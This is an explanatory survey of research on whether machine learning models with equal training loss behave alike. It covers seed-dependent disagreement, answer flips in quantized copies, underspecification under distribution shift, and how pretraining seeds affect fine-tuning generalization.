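Under the conditions described earlier, two models with exactly equal outputs have linearly related internal vectors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this is not guaranteed when the output distributions are only close in KL divergence, however close they are.

Nielsen and colleagues build a second model by rearranging the vectors that represent the labels and moving the input vectors so that each input still points towards the same best label. As they lengthen the label vectors in both models, both become nearly certain of the same labels, and the KL divergence between them tends to zero. But no linear transformation relates their input vectors, and the models still rank the unlikely labels differently. These rankings barely affect KL divergence, which gives almost no weight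 to unlikely labels or to rare prefixes. The paper also defines a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, where unlikely labels count for more, and proves that models close in this distance have similar internal vectors.

### Whether ordinary training produces such models

One could object that these models are contrived, because the unbalanced strings were added to the training data deliberately and the wrong answers in the in-context learning proof come from editing a distribution by hand.

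Reizinger and colleagues use the constructed models to show that both outcomes are compatible with the same loss, not to argue that ordinary training produces such models. If ordinary models follow the equal-count rule more often than chance, or learn in context, something other than the loss must be responsible. They attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some fitting functions rather than others. They note that in-context learning appears even in small transformers whose test loss is only near the minimum, where the loss alone doesn't guarantee it. They apply similar reasoning to models that compute the same function with different parameters but respond differently to fine-tuning.

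Mészáros and colleagues explain why more data can't replace inductive bias for prompts with probability zero. They describe an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more initial weight. In ordinary sequence prediction, the learner's predictions approach the truth with enough data, whatever the initial weights. For a prompt with probability zero, several explanations can fit all the data equally well but give different answers, so the initial weights determine the learner's answer however much data there is.

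This reply explains why ordinary models behave sensibly, but not whether they behave alike. The ordinary models in the aⁿbⁿ experiment varied from 33.9% to 62.9%, and later experiments found much larger differences without any adversarial data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so that "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules.

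Training loss was consistent across all 50 seeds, and every seed reached perfect accuracy on test questions like those in training. On questions that separate the rules, the runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy, and others kept swinging between the two. The outcome depended on additional sentences that the models only had to copy. When none of these sentences had a clause inside the subject, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them did, most runs learned it. When the sentences were mixed, the outcome could depend on the seed. Data outside the ambiguous task can therefore largely determine the behaviour that the task leaves open.

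*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same division among 79 transformers that were trained to form questions and differed essentially only in random seed. The same paper describes 270 models trained to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted both a counting rule and a nesting rule. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the data changed a model's accuracy by more than 90 percentage points on strings where the two rules give different answers. These results show that ordinary training can produce such splits, but the models were small and the tasks were designed to be ambiguous, so the results don't show how often this happens in large models.

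One kind of hidden failure is unavoidable for many transformers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model confidently copies all-zero strings of any length. Changing only the last bit to a one affects the model's outputs less and less as the string grows, so beyond some length the model will still write a zero at the end. If the model gives the correct final bit a probability of one in a million, the loss on that bit is 13.8 nats, but this adds only 0.0014 nats to the average loss over a string of 10,000 bits. The training signal that could correct the error also fades as the string grows.

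The proof covers transformers with the most common ways of encoding token positions, and assumes that the model always outputs the most likely token. Experiments with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, showed the predicted trends, though Gemma's results were noisy. Here the averaging happens within a single text, so the failure can stay hidden even if the test set contains the string.

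There is also substantial evidence that ordinary training usually extends rules sensibly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model to choose chess moves. Its training data excluded every position that requires a promoted pawn, such as one with three white queens. They gave the model no list of the rules and did not force its moves to be legal. All its moves were legal on ordinary positions. They also tested it on six sets of positions with probability zero under the training distribution. On five of these sets, 96% to 99.6% of its moves were legal. On the strangest set, where boards held up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. The quality of its play was less robust. On the knight boards, it chose the top move of the chess engine Stockfish only 2% of the time, compared with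 56% on ordinary test positions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that equal-loss language models are similar in practice. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models) and found that models trained on the same data to a similar loss also had closely matched losses on downstream tasks such as multiple-choice science questions. Model size and optimizer settings had little or no effect on this relationship, and switching between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a very different architecture, changed it only slightly. The researchers suggest that common architectures may share much the same inductive biases. But downstream losses are also averages, so they can match while the models disagree on individual questions or rare prompts.

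A shared inductive bias may not favour the intended rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that reads its whole chain of reasoning with one that solves each subtask in isolation. The two have nearly the same guarantees on familiar problems. On unfamiliar ones, the model that reads the whole chain can fail because a bias towards simplicity leads it to a shortcut, even though it can represent the true rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which models added numbers almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

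How much this matters in practice depends on how often real prompts fall outside the training distribution. A prompt can be missing from a finite training set and still have positive probability under the distribution that produced the set, as most new but ordinary sentences do. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) overlooks this distinction when it argues that inputs in practice are inherently out of support because they almost never match the training contexts exactly. The argument about rare prefixes still applies to a prompt that is missing from the training set but has positive probability, although the argument about prefixes with probability zero does not.

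## How often equal-loss models disagree on ordinary test inputs

Models with the same loss can also differ on inputs typical of the training distribution. The usual measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which two models give different outputs. For classifiers, "output" normally means the top label, so two models can count as agreeing even if their probabilities differ.

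### What the error rates allow

Suppose that each input has one right label and that two models have error rates e₁ and e₂. Wherever exactly one model is right, they disagree, and this must happen on at least |e₁ − e₂| of the inputs. Wherever they disagree, at least one model is wrong, and this can happen on at most e₁ + e₂ of the inputs. The disagreement rate d therefore has two limits:

$$|e_1-e_2|\le d\le e_1+e_2$$

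If both models have an error rate of 10%, d can be anything from 0 to 20%, depending on how many errors they share. Here are four possibilities for 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Errors | Both right | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Half shared | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| Independent | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 18% |
| None shared | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20% |

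"Independent" means that B is no more likely to err on the questions that A got wrong than on the others. With more than two labels, two models can also be wrong in different ways. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, derive the rate for uncorrelated predictions with C labels:

$$d=e_1(1-e_2)+(1-e_1)e_2+e_1e_2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

With ten labels, two such models with 10% error would disagree on 18.9% of inputs.

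### Image classifiers trained more than once

Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Runs of the same architecture reached similar loss and accuracy, but their predictions differed much more than those of checkpoints from a single run. The separate runs still disagreed less than equally accurate models with uncorrelated predictions would. Such models would disagree on 18.9% of test images at the accuracy of the best architecture (90%), and on 57.6% at the accuracy of the smallest (64%).

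The researchers also joined two trained networks by a path through parameter space. The loss is high in the middle of the straight line between the two, so they trained points on that line until their loss was low. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the resulting path, but the predictions changed substantially. A single connected region of low loss can therefore contain many different functions. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) found that networks joined by a straight low-loss line repeat each other's mistakes more often than networks from separate low-loss regions.

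Fixing the random seed doesn't always remove the differences. When Fort and colleagues repeated a training run with the same starting parameters and batches of data, the predictions were identical on Google's TPU chips but not on graphics processors.

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images disagree only slightly less often than that, although one would expect them to disagree much less. On three standard image datasets, the disagreement rate was typically between 77% and 100% of the test error. It made little difference whether the two runs differed in their starting parameters or in the order of the data. The pattern was much the same for networks trained on only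 2,000 images, which had very high error rates.

Two networks with 10% error would therefore disagree on 7.7% to 10% of inputs, close to the "half shared" row of the table. On a yes-or-no task, if the disagreement rate equals the error rate, the two networks share exactly half of their mistakes.

The paper's explanation treats all the possible runs as a group. Suppose that a share q of runs label a certain kind of picture "cat" and the rest label it "dog". Two randomly chosen runs then disagree on it with probability

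$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

The group is calibrated if a share q of those pictures really are cats. The true label is then distributed like the answer of one more run, so a random run is wrong as often as two runs disagree. It calls a dog a cat with probability q(1 − q) and a cat a dog with probability (1 − q)q, so its error rate is 2q(1 − q). If q is 0.9, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 18%.

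Jiang and colleagues proposed using this equality to estimate a model's error without labelled data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the true labels, and anyone who has those can compute the error directly. They also found that the calibration of a group of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 got worse as disagreement rose, even on ordinary test images. Error nevertheless increased almost linearly with disagreement, which their calibration measures don't explain. Their criticism applies to the explanation and the proposed use, but doesn't affect the disagreement rates, which come from comparing predictions.

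### Equal quality, different mistakes

Two runs can disagree this often and still produce models of very similar quality. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart on the 10,000 test images.

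To test whether the runs with the highest accuracy were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Jordan estimated that with unlimited test images, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would be only 0.033 points. For a thousand networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the figure was 0.034 points.

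The estimate works by subtraction. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error on n images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Any variance beyond this comes from runs that do better or worse across many images at once. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149, so little of the variation can come from real differences in quality between runs. Individual pairs of images also fit the independence assumption. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of runs and another by 60.7%, so if the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

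This is independence between images, not the independence between models in the table above. The same images are hard for all the runs, so any two runs share many errors.

Jordan's figures also show how two runs can disagree often and still have nearly the same accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.145 points is 14.5 images out of 10,000, so the sum in the formula is 14.5², or about 210. This sum is also the expected number of images that one run gets right and another gets wrong. An average run makes 558 errors. A second run avoids about 210 of them, repeats the other 348, and makes about 210 new ones, so the two runs disagree on at least 420 images on average, or 4.2% of the test set. But their true accuracies typically differ by about 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000.

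Jordan also proved that, for a calibrated yes-or-no classifier with error rate e, the variance of the test error over n examples is approximately e/(2n) if the runs have nearly equal true accuracy. The formula closely fitted results on 511 yes-or-no tasks, which Jordan made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Equally good models that are calibrated as a group should therefore vary somewhat in their test scores.

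Repeated training runs do sometimes produce models that differ in true accuracy. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, its true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. True accuracy also varied among image networks trained for only four passes through the data, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points, and among fully trained networks tested on images unlike their training data.

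Disagreement also depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the random starting weights by a factor of 25. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, the networks exceeded 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but their average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. By the lower limit on d, networks with those two accuracies must disagree on at least 26% of test images. With a well-tuned recipe, the gap disappeared and test accuracy was 94.2%. Jordan's main result therefore applies to well-tuned training that runs to completion, but not to every procedure that fits the training data.

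### Language models trained from different seeds

For language models, researchers can compare whole next-token distributions as well as top answers. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the divergence between Pythia models with different seeds passes through four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Nearly constant | Giving every token a similar probability |
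| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Matching the overall frequencies of tokens |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Getting better at learning from context |

In the third phase, the models' predictions diverge even as their loss falls, because the models start to use context in different ways. The smallest models' predictions differ about as much at the end of training as they did at the start.

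Agreement varied widely between tokens, which the average does not show. By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, and on rare tokens they were further apart than before training. Untrained models are close because each spreads its probability almost evenly. Training makes their predictions more definite, and on rare tokens these can differ from seed to seed. In examples from Fehlauer and colleagues, the KL divergence was 0.06 where the next token was "'t", as in "don't", about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking, and 2.87 for the fragment "LEY".

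*PolyPythias* reports more reassuring results for the same family of models. Across ten seeds per size, accuracy and several measures of the models' internal activity followed much the same course. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs, and both had loss spikes, so someone watching the loss would have noticed that they had gone wrong.

The individual answers were less consistent. The paper measures agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

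$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means 62.5% of answers match and 37.5% differ. The upper limit on d falls as models become more accurate, and two models can disagree this much only if their error rates average at least 19%.

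Models can also agree closely when they perform poorly. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answers.

### Compressed copies of one model

Disagreement also matters when a developer replaces a model with a cheaper, compressed copy. Quantization, a common compression method, stores each parameter with fewer bits. Developers usually check that the copy's accuracy on standard tests is close to the original's.

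In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that comparing accuracy can miss many changes in a model's answers. They counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, an 8-bit one, produced negligible flips. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%.

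Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the flip rate is the share of answers that go from right to wrong plus the share that go from wrong to right, whereas the change in accuracy is the difference between the two shares. If both shares are 5%, the flip rate is 10% and accuracy doesn't change.

The balance between right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes needs explaining, because on a four-option question a changed right answer always becomes wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only about one chance in three of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. This gap is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. In a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2,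 13.2% of the original's wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Changed wrong answers also become right somewhat more often than one time in three, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

Flips can matter even when the score is the same. Dutta and colleagues found that the copies with many flips did significantly worse than the originals in open-ended conversations. Flips may not matter if the copy's real work closely resembles the test.

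Milder compression of recent models changes far fewer answers. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three small language models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 multiple-choice decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, or a net of at most about 55 answers. Yet between 948 and 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong, and a number in the same range changed from wrong to right. The top choices matched on 98.9% to 99.2% of decisions. Merging a separately stored set of fine-tuned weights into the main model also changed 0.45% to 0.68% of top choices.

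Counting changed answers can also understate how much a model has changed. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-bit model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Its accuracy barely changed, and only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped. But the underlying scores could still shift towards those the model gives when shown an average image instead of the real one.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) relates such shifts in probability to changed answers. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals on the same text, and counted how often the most likely next token differed. This rate closely matched the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The median ratio between the rate and the total variation was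 1.05, though the match was poorer on computer code for two of the models.

KL divergence is harder to interpret because the share of changed tokens grows roughly with its square root. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, but the KL divergence in proportion to ε², so reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the share of changed tokens only about tenfold. The conversion also depends on the model and the text, and at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens changed. Felicio always compared a model with an altered copy of itself, so these figures don't directly convert the divergence between separately trained Pythia models into a disagreement rate.

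Even a low rate of disagreement per token can make long answers differ. If two models have different top tokens at 1% of positions, and these differences are independent, the models have only a 13% chance of agreeing on every token of a 200-token answer. After the first difference, they are continuing different texts.

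## How equal-loss models differ on new kinds of input and after further training

Models trained with the same recipe usually score about the same on ordinary test inputs, although some of their individual answers differ. Their scores can differ widely on unfamiliar kinds of input and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples).

### Results from 2019 and 2020

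McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same copy of BERT, already pretrained on general text. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test set, and pairs of runs gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the examples.

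The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs that a crude rule gets wrong. The rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so a model that follows it will answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would have given 50%. The best and worst runs must therefore disagree on at least 66.2% of the swaps.

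Other failures hardly varied. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", and no run got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. D’Amour and colleagues draw a general distinction here. If the training data reward the wrong rule, all runs should show the same defect, whereas underspecification should make the defect vary from run to run. (A shared defect can also come from an inductive bias that all the runs have in common.)

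Researchers looked in several fields for models that perform alike on familiar input but differently on new kinds. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Chance can't explain this spread, because independent errors on 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. A copy's accuracy on clean images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. The spread varied with the type of corruption, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

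The classifiers also disagreed more on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings. Two runs disagreed on average on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. The error rate rose too, from 24% to 74%, so the ratio of disagreement to error stayed at about two-thirds. The runs' accuracies are better evidence of real differences, because they varied more on ObjectNet than randomly distributed errors would explain, but did not on ImageNet.

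In one medical case, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. Some of the test photographs came from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, as might happen when a clinic buys new equipment. The models' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) didn't explain the difference. The researchers also compared two of the models' predicted probabilities of disease with the actual rates. The two models had nearly identical patterns of error on each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different patterns on the new one.

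McCoy and colleagues had started every fine-tuning run from the same pretrained BERT weights, and guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the same task. Standard accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the tricky sentences was 0.07. The pretraining seed systematically affected the results, as well as how closely the models' associations between professions and gender followed American employment statistics. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation between those associations and the employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models.

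### One function before fine-tuning, two after

Two models that compute the same function with different parameters can respond differently to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the parameters. For example, suppose models P and Q both compute abx + cdy from inputs x and y, where a, b, c and d are parameters. P has a = b = c = d = 1, and Q has a = 10, b = 0.1 and c = d = 1, so both compute x + y.

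Each model is then trained, in small gradient steps, on one new example with x = y = 1 and a target output of 3. In P, the products ab and cd grow at the same rate, so P ends up as 1.5x + 1.5y. In Q, ab grows about 50 times as fast as cd, because the large value of a magnifies every change in b, so Q ends up as about 1.98x + 1.02y. Both models fit the new example exactly, but at x = 1 and y = 0, P outputs 1.5 and Q outputs about 1.98. No comparison of their outputs before fine-tuning could have revealed this difference.

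Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for such differences between language models with nearly equal loss. They generated artificial text from a known grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then trained one transformer normally and another with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. To measure usefulness, they trained a linear classifier on each model's internal vectors to recover hidden grammatical symbols. The classifier scored 89.9% on one task and 49.2% on another with the normal model, compared with 83.1% and 42.3% with the other model.

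They also tested an imaginary model, a look-up table whose internal vectors are the true probabilities of the missing word. Its loss is perfect, but a classifier trained on those probabilities scored only 71.2% and 39.7%. The classifier could use the information in the normal model's internal vectors more easily than the true probabilities.

Two less drastic changes, training for longer after the loss had levelled off and using a larger model, also improved later performance at nearly constant loss. Liu and colleagues connect all these results to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters move slightly. By their measure, the loss curved more than twice as sharply around the spoiled model as around the normal one. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the random noise in ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter solutions once it has reached the minimum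 loss. The experiments used simplified text because getting close to the minimum on real large-scale data required too much computation.

Later studies found related effects in more realistic language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at each training step. They pretrained five groups of models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. In four of the five groups, the models that performed best after fine-tuning had been pretrained with more weight decay than the models with the lowest pretraining loss. In the group trained longest relative to model size, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned models.

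Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, changed the training method instead. Pretraining text comes from many sources, and the loss is an average over them. A model can reach a given average at a compromise point far from the best parameters for any one source, or at a point close to the best parameters for all of them. Chen and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each source's loss is a bowl with the same curvature a, and the best points for different sources have variance σ². With K sources, the expected loss on a new task of the same general kind is

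$$\text{training loss}+\frac{a\,\sigma^2}{K}$$

so at equal training loss, the model with the more tightly clustered best points should do better. Their method favours such clustering by rewarding updates that help several sources at once. For a model with 3 billion parameters, it left the pretraining loss nearly unchanged but raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15%. The loss on text unlike the training data fell by only 0.012. So this result is compatible with the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues that language models with equal training loss have closely matched losses elsewhere. A difference too small to stand out in a loss comparison can accompany a large difference in correct answers.

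### A world of 5,175 cities

These studies changed the training method, the model or its settings. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) changed only the random seed, then looked for what the successful runs had that the others lacked.

The experiment used an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a position on a flat map. The pretraining text consisted of statements from seven geometric tasks, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The text never gave the cities' coordinates, so a model could learn the map only from the relations between them. The models were small six-layer transformers.

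The fine-tuning task was new to the models. Given four cities, a model had to find the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth, to within 10 degrees. Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world, and in every fine-tuning question all four cities came from the same group. The test questions mixed the groups. To answer them, a model needed a single map that placed both groups correctly relative to each other. The pretraining text had mixed the groups freely, so it contained the information needed to build such a map.

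Yang and Park pretrained 278 models with different seeds, and the final losses all fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10, and models with no information linking the two groups reached up to 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization. Of the 278 models, 62 passed that threshold and 15 reached 0.30. But on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median model scored 0.89, and the models that failed on mixed questions did about as well as the others.

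Losses within the 5% band still varied, and models with lower loss tended to generalize somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41). But loss was a poor way to find the best models. Only two of the 15 that generalized best were among the 27 with the lowest loss, and a random 27 would be expected to include one or two.

Yang and Park also controlled for loss more strictly. For each of 266 seeds, they took the first checkpoint with a held-out loss of 0.960 ± 0.005 and fine-tuned it for half the usual time. Accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. The seeds ranked much as they did with the final models (correlation 0.84), so later training had mostly preserved differences that already existed at this loss.

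Randomness in fine-tuning mattered less than the pretraining seed, which explained about 74% of the variance when the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each. They also trained a model on every combination of starting parameters and data order from ten seeds. A good seed's starting parameters gave no advantage with other data orders, nor did its data order with other starting parameters.

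#### Copying outputs and copying the map

Yang and Park then tried to transfer the ability of one of the three best models to two weak ones. In the first method, a weak model continued training on ordinary pretraining text while learning to match the strong model's next-token probabilities. In the second, it learned to match the strong model's internal activity at the fifth of the six layers, where they had read out each model's map of the cities. In both cases, they then fine-tuned the weak model while still training it to match the strong one.

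| Treatment | Weak model 1 | Weak model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copying outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Copying outputs, five times the pressure | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Copying internal activity | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Copying the strong model's outputs made the weak models more like it. The share of positions where a weak model had the same top token as the strong one rose from 0.81 to 0.83 in one case and 0.84 in the other. But the ability to generalize transferred, at least partly, only when the strong model's internal activity was copied.

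Making the outputs more similar on pretraining text didn't help, but the experiment doesn't show whether identical outputs would, because the outputs still differed at about one position in six. Much of that remaining disagreement is probably harmless. Some tokens are unpredictable, such as the digits of whichever city comes next, and a tiny shift in probability can change the top choice. The KL divergence from the strong model had also fallen to between 0.02 and 0.03.

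Two further experiments support the idea that the map is what matters. In a separate version of the setup, giving the models the cities' true coordinates throughout training raised accuracy on mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90. Coordinates shuffled among the cities left accuracy at 0.17, so a consistent label for each city wasn't enough.

They also pretrained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 such runs passed the threshold. After further training on the missing relations, still none of 25 runs passed, but copying the internal activity of a model pretrained on mixed text raised one of them to 0.32.

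#### The test on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated part of this with the Pythia models, whose seeds Fehlauer and colleagues compared. Yang and Park used ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on text that gave the city where each of 400 invented people lived and the country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the text also included questions that combined the two facts ("in which country does X live?"). They then tested the models on the same question about the other 160.

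After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds of the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 across seeds of the larger one. Training the worst small model to copy a strong one's activity at the tenth of its 12 layers raised its accuracy from 0.222 to 0.403. A control that held the weak model close to its original activity reached only 0.256. With the larger models, copying at deep layers beat this control in 22 of 24 combinations of models, layers and settings. Copying outputs instead brought agreement on the next token to between 92% and 96%, but accuracy stayed close to that of fine-tuning alone.

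The Pythia test is weaker evidence than the synthetic one about models with equal loss, because it had no matched-loss control. The ten larger runs include the two outliers with loss spikes that *PolyPythias* described, so loss might have predicted part of the variation among the ten. The result is also harder to interpret because one of the two strong larger models scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park chose it because it did well when they restricted changes to its internal activity. Copying therefore transferred something useful that the model's score after ordinary fine-tuning didn't reflect.

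The main experiment has limits too. Its models are tiny, their text is artificial, and the best copies in the table reached only 0.28, although 0.90 was possible with a correct map. Yang and Park don't know which property of a map makes it good for fine-tuning, and none of the measures they tried reliably identified the good models. Yang and Park leave open whether pretraining at a much larger scale produces the same lottery.

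### What widens and narrows the spread

The seed can matter this much in some settings and hardly at all in others, so something about the training must control the size of the effect. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, using 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and update an internal state as they go. They use "solution degeneracy" to mean the variety among networks that solve the same task equally well.

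The researchers used four tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must report which was larger. In the others, it remembers the latest signal on each of several channels, produces a wave of a requested frequency, or tracks its position from its speed and direction. They trained each network until its loss reached a fixed threshold for the task. They then doubled the length of the delay or the whole trial and measured the standard deviation of the loss across 50 networks. They also compared the networks' weights and the way their internal states changed over time.

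| What the researchers increased | Spread in behaviour on longer trials | Differences in internal dynamics | Differences in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Network size | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalties favouring simpler weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Strength of feature learning | Larger | Smaller | Larger |

Harder tasks had more channels, longer delays or an additional quantity to report. Such tasks leave fewer ways to succeed, which fits a suggestion by McCoy and colleagues that training data covering more linguistic phenomena would make runs more consistent. The result for network size depends on an adjustment Huang and colleagues made to the training, to cancel larger networks' normal tendency to rely more on the random features they start with. Without the adjustment, a larger network can end up with more varied internal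 dynamics.

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of using the random ones it began with. Increasing it made the networks' internal dynamics more alike but their behaviour on longer trials less alike. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the average loss on the longer trials also rose. A standard deviation usually grows with the average, so part of the wider spread may reflect worse performance. Either way, networks with similar internal dynamics on familiar trials can behave differently on longer ones.

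The losses in this study were only roughly equal. Within each group of networks, the standard deviation of the final training loss was about 1% to 18% of the mean. These differences were tiny compared with the loss before training, and they weren't correlated with how much the networks' behaviour varied.

### Why ordinary scores missed the differences

In most of these experiments, researchers fix the training data and the type of model, vary something that barely affects the usual score, and then test the models on something that score doesn't cover. They choose a test that they expect to separate the models. McCoy and colleagues found wide variation in only one of six main categories of sentence pairs, and the photograph test used the highest level of corruption. The ranges therefore show how much equally good models can differ, but can't be used to estimate how often they do in everyday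 use.

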